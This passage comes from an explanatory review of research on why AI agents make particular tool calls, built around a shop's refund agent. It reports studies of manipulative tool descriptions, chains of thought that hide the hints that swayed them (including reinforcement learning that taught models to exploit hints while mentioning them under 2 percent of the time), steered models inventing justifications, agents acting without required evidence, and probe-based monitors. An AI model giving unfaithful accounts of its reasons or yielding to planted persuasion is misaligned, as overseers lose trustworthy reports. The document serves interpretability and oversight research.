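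The pairs can add up to more than 100 because a model may call both copies. With the combined edit, both models used the edited copy more than ten times as often as the original. The effects varied by model, and the claim about user numbers barely affected Qwen2.5-7B. Across ten models, the copy with the sentence in the first row was called in 81.8 percent of cases on average, compared with 7.3 percent for the original. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, called the copy with that sentence in 87.2 percent of cases and never correctly called the original. Faghih and colleagues suggest that reasoning may amplify such preferences but leave this for others to test. They measured calls and arguments, not what the models said about their choices.

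These edits were deliberate attempts to attract calls. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, looked for preferences among real services as their providers describe them. They assembled ten groups of five interchangeable services, for tasks such as weather forecasting and translation, and wrote 100 queries for each group. Seven models answered every query five times, with a different service at the top of the list each time. The researchers measured bias as

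δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|,

where Pᵢ is the share of calls that went to service i and K is the number of services. An even spread over five services gives 0, and always choosing the same one gives 0.8. The models' averages ranged from 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same measure for positions in the list ranged from 0.17 for the largest Qwen3 model to 0.50 for DeepSeek.

Descriptions accounted for part of this. When the researchers swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular service in each group, the distribution of Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices shifted by 0.34 on the same scale. Similarity between the query and the description was the best predictor of which service a model chose, but a linear model with seven such features explained less than 40 percent of the variation. Promotional wording had little consistent influence. This doesn't necessarily contradict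 Faghih and colleagues' result, since ordinary listings may contain nothing as forceful as an instruction to call the tool whenever possible.

Some preferences may come from training rather than the prompt. Blankenstein and colleagues continued training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on text saturated with one service's metadata. With the same prompts and settings, that service's share of calls in its group rose from 0.6 to 12.8 percent. A reviewer could not find this cause in a run record.

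The models in this study wrote a short chain of thought before each call, so the researchers could have compared the models' stated reasons with the measured preferences. They report only a preliminary look, in which models often didn't explicitly justify their choice of service, and leave systematic analysis for later. In their proposed remedy, a smaller model selects the services that can handle the request, and software then picks one of them at random. An explanation layer would then have to report that the choice among those services was random. The software has to log this, because an agent asked for a reason could easily invent one.

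*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested the effects of praise and information separately. In the two main studies, whose hypotheses Wang fixed before collecting data, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini saw listings for two tools and had to call one. Adding four phrases of praise with no checkable content raised nano's choice of the praised tool from 53 to 96 percent and mini's from 47 to 90 percent. In the kinds of application Wang had held back for a final check, the gains were 35 and 31 points. A verifiable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, increased selection about as much as a single superlative.

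Praise could also draw the models towards a tool that couldn't do the job. When a tool's numeric limit was too small for the task, praise raised nano's choice of it from 16 to 51 percent and mini's from 0 to 21 percent. In one such task, the user had a 300 MB file and the praised tool accepted at most 5 MB. Neither model ever chose a tool that lacked the required region or language. Wang separated the kinds of limit after seeing the data, so this difference is weaker evidence than the main result. Presenting the limits as separate fields and leaving out the praise raised nano's choice of the capable tool from 49 to 88 percent.

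The order of the list also affected which tool the models chose. With identical descriptions, both models chose the first tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second. In an earlier exploratory study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead chose the second tool in 79 percent of such trials. These trials would make a good test of stated reasons because Wang balanced the names and positions, so no difference in quality could account for the preference. If a model said it chose the first tool for its detailed forecasts, that would not explain why it chose that tool over the second, whose description included the same forecasts. Wang had registered a hypothesis about reasoning traces but did not run that part of the study.

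The refund agent chooses between tools that do different things, so list order and description may matter less. In Wang's data, order had no effect on nano when a coverage restriction determined which tool to use. But the shop's approval rule is a numeric limit written in prose, and praise beside such limits led nano to choose the wrong tool about half the time. If the description of issue_refund called it the best way to keep customers happy, the shop could delete that phrase and see whether the agent escalates more often.

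### Hints and whether explanations mention them

Hint experiments, like Eftekharizadeh's test with the unnamed expert, measure both the effect of a cue and what the model writes about it. The researcher first asks a question without the cue, then asks it again with a cue that points to a particular answer, for example a note that the user thinks it is B. The researcher keeps the cases in which the model switches to the suggested answer and counts how many of the explanations acknowledge the cue:

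acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose explanation acknowledges the cue / all switched answers

For the refund agent, the cue could be the threatened review. Say the shop collects 150 complaints that the agent escalates when the customer makes no threat. The shop then adds a threat to each, and the agent refunds 60 of them. If 15 of the 60 stated reasons mention the threat, the acknowledgement rate is 25 percent. However, a model's choices can vary between identical runs. If rerunning the unchanged complaints produced 6 refunds, about a tenth of the 60 switches might be chance, and a reason that left out the threat in those cases could be faithful.

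According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test. They added biasing features to prompts for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Some were patterns in the position of the right answers, and others were answers attributed to an authority. These features systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations never mentioned them.

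Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. According to Young, they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on questions from MMLU, which spans academic subjects, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science. They used six kinds of hint: sycophancy (an answer the user suggests), consistency, visual patterns, metadata, grader hacking and unethical information. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so the length of an explanation was not evidence that it was complete.

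Chen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning that rewarded correct outcomes modestly increased how often models acknowledged hints, but the improvement then levelled off. When reinforcement learning led a model to use hints more often to earn reward, the model mentioned them in its reasoning less than 2 percent of the time. Similarly, a customer-service agent whose developer rewards it for closing complaints might learn to give in to threats without mentioning them in its reasoning.

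Young repeated the experiment with the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. They included DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, Qwen3.5-27B and other releases from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged consistency hints least often, at 35.5 percent, followed by sycophancy hints at 53.9 percent.

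The low rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 therefore don't hold for reasoning models in general. But the percentages depend on who or what judges whether an explanation acknowledges a hint. In related work on the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three automated methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For sycophancy hints, two of the methods agreed barely more than they would by chance. A gap of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence that they differ.

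The location of the explanation made a larger difference. In a keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the hint's influence internally and suppress it in their answers. A keyword count is weak evidence for that, since an answer may leave out the hint for brevity, and the reasoning may contain the keyword because the model is restating the prompt. The gap still matters for explanation layers, because a reason field or a short message to the user is more like a final answer than like the reasoning behind it, which some providers hide. A reviewer who reads only such text may therefore learn of fewer influences than the higher figure suggests.

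How often a model acknowledges a cue also depends on the kind of cue. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A rate measured with another cue might therefore be far off, so one would need to test the threatened review itself.

Turpin, Chen, Young and their colleagues used questions with a fixed set of answers, whereas the description studies used tool calls and didn't systematically examine reasons. A researcher could easily combine the two designs by adding Faghih and colleagues' persuasive sentence to one of two identical tools, keeping the requests in which the model's choice changes, and checking whether its reason mentions the sentence. The rate of such mentions might differ from the rates for questions, because an agent's context can contain dozens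 of earlier results and its reason field may hold one sentence, whereas a reasoning model would write several pages.

### Withholding the evidence for an action

Tool calls also depend on what the agent has learned from earlier calls. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, studied whether agents establish the necessary facts before they act, and what they do when a decisive fact is missing. They built a benchmark of 656 invented cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. Each action a comes with a set R(a) of required facts, and

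Supported(a) ⇔ every fact r in R(a) is established before a.

The facts must concern the right item. If a customer reports a duplicate charge, reading the amount of the first charge doesn't establish the amount of the second, even when the two are equal. Software checks the sequence of calls and results against these requirements without reading the model's reasoning. People who reviewed 300 of the software's judgements disagreed with 5.

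The researchers tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two harnesses (the software that runs the agent loop). In cases that called for a single action, the agents made between 37 and 67 percent of their attempts before completing the required investigation. When they completed the investigation first, nine of the ten combinations of model and harness succeeded at least 93 percent of the time. The choice of harness could make a large difference. GLM-5.2 acted too early in 66 percent of these cases in one harness and in 29 percent in the other, where it more often failed to act at all. An explanation that cites only the customer and the policy would miss the harness's influence.

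The researchers also gave three of the combinations complete evidence for a valid action and asked whether the action was permissible. These agents answered correctly in 95 to 99 percent of cases, but succeeded in only 28 to 52 percent when they had to gather the evidence and take the action themselves. The comparison doesn't show how much of this gap comes from gathering the evidence and how much from constructing the action. In a control where the agents still had to gather evidence but only judged a proposed action, the gaps were much smaller, and one was reversed. Even so, a refund agent that correctly explains the policy afterwards, with every record in front of it, may not have checked those records before issuing the refund.

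In their main intervention, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 single-action cases. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, each in the harness associated with its family. Withholding the record made the agents 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to act, so the evidence influenced them, but they still acted in about half the cases. In 22 of the cases, the researchers could instead change a field to contradict a condition for the action, which reduced the probability of acting by 55 to 70 percentage points.

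In 65 of the 66 runs where the agent acted without the record, it had queried the affected tool at some point. These counts don't show whether the agent asked for the missing record itself, or noticed that it was missing before acting. A reason such as "I checked the customer's eligibility and issued the refund" could therefore be literally true even if the check turned up nothing decisive.

The researchers then kept the record unavailable and varied how the agent learned about the case. The table gives the number of cases, out of 43, in which each agent still acted:

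| Condition | DeepSeek | GLM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record unavailable | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| The agent receives the relevant tool responses as a package | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| The requester says someone has checked the record and found it satisfactory | 6 | 10 | 6 |

The requester's assurance made all three agents less willing to act. It may have drawn attention to the missing record, or the models may have treated an unsupported assurance as suspicious. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Adding urgency, or a warning that missing evidence does not imply safety, had no clear effect on any of the three.

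This result should make a reviewer cautious about guessing causes from a transcript. The threat in the headphones case looks like pressure to pay, but it could have made the agent more careful, and only a test could show which effect it had. Lin and colleagues measured actions and did not analyse stated reasons. They say their method captures observable support, not whether the model internally relied on it.

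### What changed inputs leave open

A factor can influence an agent even if removing it changes nothing. For example, the refund agent might pay whenever a customer either threatens a bad review or mentions years of loyalty. If a message contains both, deleting either one leaves the refund in place, so each factor looks irrelevant when tested alone. Testing every combination shows that both matter. If a refund counts as 1 and an escalation as 0, the score is 0 with neither factor and 1 with either or both, and each factor has a Shapley value of ½. But every additional factor doubles the number of combinations, and the shop can test only the factors it has thought of.

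Hint experiments have a related limitation because they count only the answers that a hint changed. A model may also use a hint to support an answer it would have given anyway, and if its explanation leaves out the hint, the experiment won't detect the omission. Mentioning a hint doesn't prove that the model used it either, since a model can discuss a hint and then reach the same answer by its own reasoning.

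The changed inputs may also be unlike anything the agent meets in practice. Wang's models had to call one of two tools and could not ask a question or decline. An agent without issue_refund faces a task that the shop would never give it. Young notes that planted hints differ from ordinary prompts, though Arcuschin and colleagues found frequent unfaithfulness in ordinary prompts too. Small edits raise the same concern to a lesser degree. Deleting the customer's threat also makes her message shorter and politer, so the shop should compare the shortened message with one that replaces the threat with a neutral sentence of similar length. Wang used neutral filler to keep descriptions equally long. Steering, which changes the model's activations instead of its input, avoids rewriting the message but can also put the model in an unusual state.

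Finally, these experiments yield rates, while a reviewer often has to explain one call. Suppose the shop replays the headphones conversation 200 times, half with the threat and half without it, and the agent pays the refund in 90 of the 100 replays with the threat and 30 of the 100 without it. At most 30 of the 90 refunds would have happened anyway, so at least two thirds of them depended on the threat. That is strong evidence that the agent responds to threats and a good reason to change it, but the original refund may have been one that the agent would have paid anyway.

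## Experiments on the model's internal states

Changing an agent's inputs can show that a threat makes refunds more likely, but it can't show when the agent chose to issue a refund. This timing matters for any explanation layer that relies on reasoning text, because a model could choose issue_refund before it writes any reasoning. Researchers who have the model's weights can look for such a choice inside the network, and can also alter the internal state to see whether the tool call changes.

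### Probes and steering vectors

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token. Call the list for one token at one layer h. A probe is a small classifier that reads information from h, usually by logistic regression:

p = σ(wᵀh + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The term wᵀh is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, b shifts that sum, and σ turns the result into a probability. To build a probe for tool calls, researchers run the model on many requests, save the activations from the same point in each run, and label each run by whether the model went on to call a tool. They fit w and b on some of the runs, without changing the model, and test the probe on the rest.

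Most of the studies below evaluate probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen run with a tool call a higher score than a randomly chosen run without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A high AUROC shows that the activations contain information that predicts the call, but not that the model uses it. Steering tests whether changing the activations changes the call. A common steering vector is the difference between two averages:

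v = μ₊ − μ₋

h′ = h + αv

Here μ₊ is the average activation in runs with a call, μ₋ is the average in runs without one, and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool and a negative α pushes it away.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. If activations average (3, 1) in runs with a tool call and (1, 2) in runs without one, then v = (2, −1). A probe with w = (2, −1) and b = −2.5 would assign a new state, (1.5, 2), a call probability of 0.18. Adding v once moves the state to (3.5, 1) and raises the probability to 0.97. The model still has to be run with the changed state to find out whether it calls a tool.

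### Decisions that precede the reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used both methods to ask whether reasoning models decide before they reason. They studied two open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. In the first, When2Call, the model should call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or say that it can't help, depending on the request. The second, taken from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixes simple requests that a tool can handle with requests that don't fit any available tool.

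The researchers trained separate probes for different layers and different points in the reasoning. Just before the first reasoning token, the best probes predicted whether the model would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.95 in three. These early predictions agreed with those at the end of the reasoning in over 80 percent of cases, and the final predictions matched the model's action almost perfectly.

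They then built a steering vector from the activations just before the reasoning and tested it on 100 held-out cases for each model, benchmark and direction. These are the percentages of decisions that flipped at the strongest setting, with the models reasoning before they acted:

| Model | Benchmark | From calling to not calling | From not calling to calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49 | 62 |
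| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58 | 79 |

As a control, the researchers steered with a vector of similar size that separated true from false answers in an unrelated task. It flipped none of the decisions, so a disturbance of that size was not enough on its own to produce the effect.

In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool was set_volume. Without steering, the model reasoned that the tool couldn't play music and declined. With a vector steering it towards a tool call, it identified the same mismatch but then argued that, because the user wanted the song and the function was set_volume, it should set the volume to 100. A reader could see that this argument was bad, but couldn't tell from it that a vector had influenced the model.

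To find out how often this happened, the researchers had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare each steered response with the normal one and assign it to one of six categories. Steering induced 215 calls, and the two judges chose the same category for 161 of them. In 108 of these, the model invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call. In another 48, it acknowledged an obstacle, such as a missing detail, and dismissed it on weak grounds. Together, these make up 97 percent of the calls on which the judges agreed.

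Suppressed calls differed in that the model rarely invented support, doing so in only 4 of the 88 cases on which the judges agreed. It wavered between actions in 32, hedged at much greater length in 29 and argued fluently for the new action in 23. For example, Qwen3-4B normally searched straight away when a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. Under steering, it wrote nearly three times as much, discussed whether the tool needed a state as well as a city, and asked the user for more details. A reviewer could easily mistake this effect of steering for sensible caution.

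The high rate for induced calls partly reflects the task. When a request lacks a detail the tool requires, the model has to invent a value to make the call, whether or not it is trying to justify anything. The judges also knew which response the researchers had steered and in which direction. Still, the examples show that a model can write relevant-sounding reasoning for an action without mentioning what caused it.

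### Why early prediction doesn't make the reasoning idle

Esakkiraja and colleagues ask whether some of the reasoning is "partly performative", but their probe results alone can't establish this. If a user asks for today's weather and the agent has a weather tool, anyone could predict the call from the request, yet the agent might still need its reasoning to decide to make it. An early probe may likewise be detecting features of the request that make a call likely, rather than a decision the model has already made.

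About 5 percent of the way through the reasoning, predictability dropped, then recovered. The models may have been reconsidering, or the information may only have become harder for a linear probe to read. The early and final readings agreed in just over 80 percent of cases, so they differed in nearly a fifth. If calls and non-calls were equally common, two unrelated readings would agree half the time. The early state therefore shows a strong leaning, but in a sizeable minority of cases the outcome may have depended on what the model wrote afterwards.

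Steering doesn't isolate the early state either. The researchers computed the vector from activations before the reasoning, but they applied it while the model read the prompt and throughout its output, so it was still influencing the model when it wrote its reasoning and began the call. To test the early state alone, they would have had to apply the vector only before the first reasoning token.

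One comparison suggests that reasoning contributed to the steering's effect. When Qwen3-4B acted without reasoning, the strongest steering induced tool calls in 29 percent of When2Call cases, compared with 62 percent when it reasoned first. The gap was in the same direction in the model's other three tests at that strength. The vector may have altered the reasoning, which then altered the action, but longer outputs also gave the vector more tokens to act on.

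The decisions that flipped also seem to have been less clear-cut. In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, the models' normal reasoning was longer on average in the cases that flipped than in those that did not, though in one combination the difference was tiny. For tool calls induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, it averaged 420 tokens in the cases that flipped and 158 in those that did not.

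Finally, the strongest settings put the model in an unusual state. An α of 12 moves the activations by twelve times the average distance between calling and not calling. At an α of 4, still a large shift, only 3 to 16 percent of decisions flipped in reasoning mode. In one case where strong steering failed to flip the decision, the model's output began with a statement that it needed a weather function, which wasn't among its tools. Rationalisations produced under such conditions show that models can reason this way, but not how often they ordinarily do.

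### Whether to call a tool at all

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) found a much cleaner effect in a simpler setting. They studied Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off, so that the first token it wrote showed whether it was calling a tool. They built 500 pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. The model called a tool when the request used a verb such as "write" or "build", and answered in text when it used one such as "discuss" or "explore". The researchers kept only pairs in which the verb made this difference.

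They calculated the difference in activations within each of 300 pairs, at layer 24 and the last token of the prompt, and averaged the results into one vector. Adding this vector only at that layer and token made the model call a tool in all 200 of the remaining "discuss"-type requests. Subtracting it stopped all the calls in the matching "write"-type requests. The vector didn't have to be multiplied by 12 to have these effects, which supports the idea that it captures something the model uses.

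The same vector worked less reliably in long runs from τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents, where the model had 16 to 43 tools and thousands of tokens of context. Adding it turned 70.0 percent of text responses into tool calls, and subtracting it stopped 36.7 percent of tool calls. Random vectors of the same length changed 0.0 percent of text responses and 1.5 percent of tool calls. Vectors built the same way also worked in six other models, although the one for Granite-3.3-8B transferred poorly to new kinds of request.

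Gong and colleagues then looked for the origin of this state. An agent's prompt includes a template that shows the model how to format a tool call. With this template and no other instructions, Qwen3-8B's average probability of calling a tool was above 0.99, even for "discuss"-type requests. Without the template, the probability was close to zero. With the full prompt, it was 0.85 for neutrally worded requests and 0.004 for "discuss"-type ones.

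To examine how the wording lowered this probability, the researchers used transcoders, which approximate the output of part of a layer as a sum of many features. Verbs like "discuss" activated features that made a tool call less likely, while verbs like "write" mostly left the existing tendency unchanged. Switching off five of these features, out of 655,360, raised the call rate for requests with verbs like "discuss" to 25.5 percent.

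A tool call may therefore happen because nothing suppressed a default. An agent that explains the call by citing the user's request would leave out the template that created the default. If the refund happened in a similar way, a good answer to "why issue_refund instead of escalate_to_human?" might be that the approval rule failed to suppress a tendency to pay. This is a hypothesis, because Gong and colleagues studied only whether the model called a tool.

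*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models had to start each step with a heading, such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "Search", and the researchers steered their activations as they wrote the marker that opens the heading. On maths problems, this cut Llama-3.1-8B's average number of tool calls from 1.93 to 0.35, while its accuracy fell only from 51.0 to 48.3 percent, so many of the calls were apparently unnecessary.

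The vectors also had side effects. On questions that needed up-to-date information, steering barely changed how many tool calls Mistral-Nemo made (1.19 before, 1.20 after), but the model's accuracy fell from 59 to 47 percent. Steering may have led it to make worse calls or use their results less effectively.

Chen and colleagues' most useful result for explanation layers is that, in Llama-3.1-70B, the direction that best distinguished code steps from reasoning steps was a poor way to control which type of step the model took. A probe separated the two types perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. But when the researchers steered along the probe's direction, the model still made 1.235 calls per maths problem, compared with 0.235 when they used the difference between averages. A reviewer shouldn't assume that a signal caused a call just because a probe can read it.

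### Which tool the model calls

The choice between issue_refund and escalate_to_human is a choice between two tools, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied directly. For each tool, they averaged the model's activations at the last prompt token over two or three requests that called for it. To steer from tool a to tool b, they added a multiple of

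d = h̄_b − h̄_a,

where h̄_a and h̄_b are the two averages. With a list of 15 invented tools, this switched the call to the chosen tool in 56 to 78 percent of the 210 possible pairs, depending on which of eight models they used. Without steering, the models named that tool in at most 1 percent of pairs. In the three models where the researchers tried random vectors of the same length, these switched no more than 3 of the 210.

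In the last layer, this kind of steering vector might simply raise the score of the target tool's name. Wu and colleagues tested this by removing the part of the vector that pointed towards the tools' names. Almost all of the effect disappeared in the last layer, but 92 to 100 percent of the switches remained at the best middle layers of the same three models. Some of the choice therefore forms before the model scores possible names.

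The vectors couldn't separate similar tools. Steering never switched the call between send_email and send_message. On a list of real services from ToolBench, steering usually led the model to the right domain, such as finance, but to the right service in only 23 to 37 percent of pairs. The tools issue_refund and escalate_to_human perform fairly different actions, which should help, but both would come up in response to the same complaints.

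A separate program given only the text of the request identified the appropriate tool about as well as a probe of the model's activations did. A probe that appears to detect the agent's decision may therefore be detecting only the topic of the request. Before a shop treats a probe's output as evidence of the agent's choice, it should check whether the customer's message alone would have given the same answer.

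Wu and colleagues also looked at the arguments the models wrote after being switched to a different tool. When they steered Gemma 3 4B from a translation tool to a calculator, the model asked the calculator to evaluate "translate('hello', 'fr')". Giving the model the new tool's name without steering produced similar adaptations. A model can therefore adapt the text it writes after a tool's name to suit a tool it had no good reason to use, and this text could include a reason field placed there.

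### Needing a tool and calling one

Agents often explain a tool call by saying they needed the information. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined whether models call tools when they need them. They asked four models each question ten times without a tool. If a model answered wrongly even once, they counted a tool as necessary for that model and that question. They then offered the model a calculator for arithmetic, or a search tool for factual questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark.

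The models often called a tool when they didn't need one or failed to call one when they did. These mismatches occurred on 26.5 to 54.0 percent of arithmetic questions and 30.8 to 41.8 percent of factual questions. The type of error varied by model. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made unnecessary calls on 38.2 percent of all questions, while Llama-3.2-3B failed to make a necessary call on 39.0 percent.

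The researchers trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. Both often worked well, though need was harder to predict for factual questions. In the late layers at the last prompt token, just before the model writes its first word, the two probes' directions were nearly at right angles. When the researchers traced two models' errors in detail, they found that the first probe had usually predicted the need correctly, but the model's action didn't match it. They call this a "knowing-doing gap".

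The result is important, but "knowing" may be too strong. The need probe was trained on records of which questions the model got wrong. Long sums are easy to recognise, and the model is likely to get them wrong, so the probe could succeed by detecting length even if the model doesn't represent anything like "I need a calculator". The right angle between the two signals is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The finding is consistent with the signals being largely unrelated at that point, but it doesn't rule out an influence earlier in the network.

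The need signal was nevertheless useful. When the researchers used the probe to force or block calls on held-out arithmetic questions, Qwen3-8B's mismatches fell from 41.6 to 9.4 percent. The model's activations therefore contained information about its own limits that its normal behaviour didn't reflect. An agent that says "I looked this up because I wasn't sure" could be right that it was likely to make a mistake, even if that risk had nothing to do with why it made the call.

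### Monitors for need, risk and error

Other researchers have built probes that warn about a tool call before it runs. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) built such probes at the bank Barclays for two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. One probe predicts whether the next step requires a tool, and another predicts whether the next tool action is low, medium or high risk.

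They wanted warnings that a person could inspect. A probe on ordinary activations gives a score but no indication of what produced it, because a single activation value usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. They therefore first passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of features:

z = φ(W h + b)

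W and b are learned values, and φ is a function that leaves most features at zero. During training, a second part of the network learns to rebuild the original activations from z. Since only a few features are active at a time, each may represent one recognisable thing, such as passwords or dates. A language model suggests a label for a feature by summarising the texts that activate it most.

On held-out data, the tool-need probe was right in 75.3 percent of steps for GPT-OSS and 71.4 percent for Gemma. Probes on the ordinary activations were more accurate than those on the readable features. When GPT-OSS replayed similar tasks, it missed 34.2 percent of the tool calls it should have made, and the probe flagged about three quarters of those omissions. But in the held-out test, the GPT-OSS probe also predicted a need for a tool in 23 percent of the steps that required none.

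The risk probe's accuracy was higher, at 90.3 percent for GPT-OSS and 88.5 percent for Gemma. Labelling every action low-risk would have scored 88.8 and 86.7 percent, because most actions in the data were low-risk. The probe found 49 of 69 high-risk actions for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma. It was weakest on medium-risk actions, finding 24 of 42 and 21 of 45. A refund would probably be medium-risk, since that tier covers limited changes to records. Tatsat and Shater assigned the risk levels by keyword, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise words such as "password".

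They also tested which features mattered to the tool-need probe. Switching off the top ten features for GPT-OSS changed the probe's answer in 4 of 10 steps. As they point out, this shows which features the monitor relied on, but not whether the model relied on them too. To test that, they would have had to switch off the features while the model was generating the call.

In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that a finished call was wrong. They tested 18 open-weight models on 750 BFCL examples each, then excluded models with an accuracy of 80 percent or less. Probes at the last token of the call detected errors with an AUROC above 0.80 in most models, and they worked better in larger ones. Many probes also scored above 0.75 on types of error that were missing from their training data, which suggests that they detected something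 more general than the signs of a particular mistake.

Such a monitor could catch errors that ordinary checks miss. If the agent wrote amount_eur as 1800 instead of 180, the call would still match the tool's schema because 1800 is a valid number. A probe might flag the error after the model finishes the call but before the software pays the money. Wu and colleagues found that calls were more likely to be wrong when a request was about equally close to two tools' average activations. This signal is available earlier, but it gave AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.78.

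Even with these scores, most warnings can be false. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 refund calls are wrong, and a monitor catches 80 percent of them while also flagging 20 percent of the correct ones. It would produce 16 correct warnings and 196 false ones. That might be acceptable if a warning only prompts a member of staff to check the call, but not if a reviewer treats it as evidence that a particular refund was a mistake.

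### What a reading adds to an explanation

An explanation layer could store a probe's reading next to the agent's stated reason. For the refund, it might record that issue_refund was already much more likely than escalate_to_human before the reasoning began. If the agent then claimed to have chosen the refund by carefully weighing the approval rule, a reviewer would have reason to doubt that account. If the reading changed partway through the reasoning, the reviewer would know which passage to examine.

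The shop wouldn't need to record these activations while the agent was working. Yeats and colleagues first generated all their calls with fast software that exposed only the last layer, then ran the stored prompts and calls through another version of each model to collect activations from more layers. An auditor could do the same months later with the original model and the exact input, including any hidden reasoning. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, this recomputes the original run's activations, apart from small numerical differences.

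Experiments on a model's internal states require access to its weights, or at least to software that exposes its activations. All the probing and steering experiments in this section used open-weight models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. A company that uses a closed model through a provider's interface receives only text and perhaps some token probabilities. The provider could run probes itself and return the scores, but the company would have to trust them. Even with full access, the company would need to recheck its probes after changing the model or the prompt. Tatsat and Shater moved their monitor to a new benchmark without retraining it and concluded that its thresholds needed recalibrating.

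A more fundamental limitation is that a probe can predict an agent's action without identifying the reason for it. "Issue_refund: 0.93" predicts a refund but doesn't show whether the damage or the threat led to it. Feature labels indicate the reason slightly better. Among the features that contributed most to Tatsat and Shater's tool-need probe for GPT-OSS were "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language". A complaint about a 180-euro order that quotes the refund policy contains both, whatever the agent's reason for paying. None of these readings shows whether the agent had permission to pay.

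To turn a reading into a causal claim, the shop would have to find an internal signal for the suspected factor and show that the refund depended on it. Eftekharizadeh's *What Would Falsify It?* sets a demanding standard for such evidence by comparing the effect with that of a direction fitted to scrambled labels. Scrambling removes the link to the concept but keeps the activations and the fitting method the same, so only the part of an effect that exceeds this control is evidence about the concept itself. In one of his models, the control reproduced most of the effect.

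Most of the steering studies used controls that were easier to beat. Wu, Gong and their colleagues compared their vectors with random ones, and Esakkiraja and colleagues used a direction from an unrelated task. A random vector mostly points in directions in which the model's activations hardly vary, so it may have little effect even at the same length. Chen and colleagues used shuffled labels for Llama-3.1-70B and found a much weaker effect than with the real vector. The gaps in the other studies are large enough that shuffled labels probably wouldn't account for them, but the published comparisons don't rule this out.

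If the shop ran its agent on an open-weight model, it could fit a direction in the model's activations that separates complaints with a threat from complaints without one, then subtract it while the agent handled 100 new complaints with threats. As a control, it could repeat the test with a direction fitted to scrambled labels. Suppose subtracting the first direction cut refunds from 90 to 35. If the scrambled direction cut them only to 88, the shop would have good evidence that the agent's internal representation of the threat affected its decisions. If the scrambled direction cut them to 40, most of the drop would have nothing to do with threats. If neither direction changed anything, the test would be inconclusive, and the shop would have to go back to deleting the threat from the message and counting refunds.

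## Studies of recorded agent runs

Probing and steering require access to a model's activations, but a company can keep run records for any agent, including one built on a closed model. Researchers can compare what agents wrote with the calls they made and measure how often the agents' plans, reasoning and reports disagree with their actions. Some of these disagreements show that a stated reason is false, but the comparison can't show what happened inside the model.

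### Plans, actions and closing reports

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection, and contain 355,942 tool calls. About 83 percent of the sessions used Claude Code.

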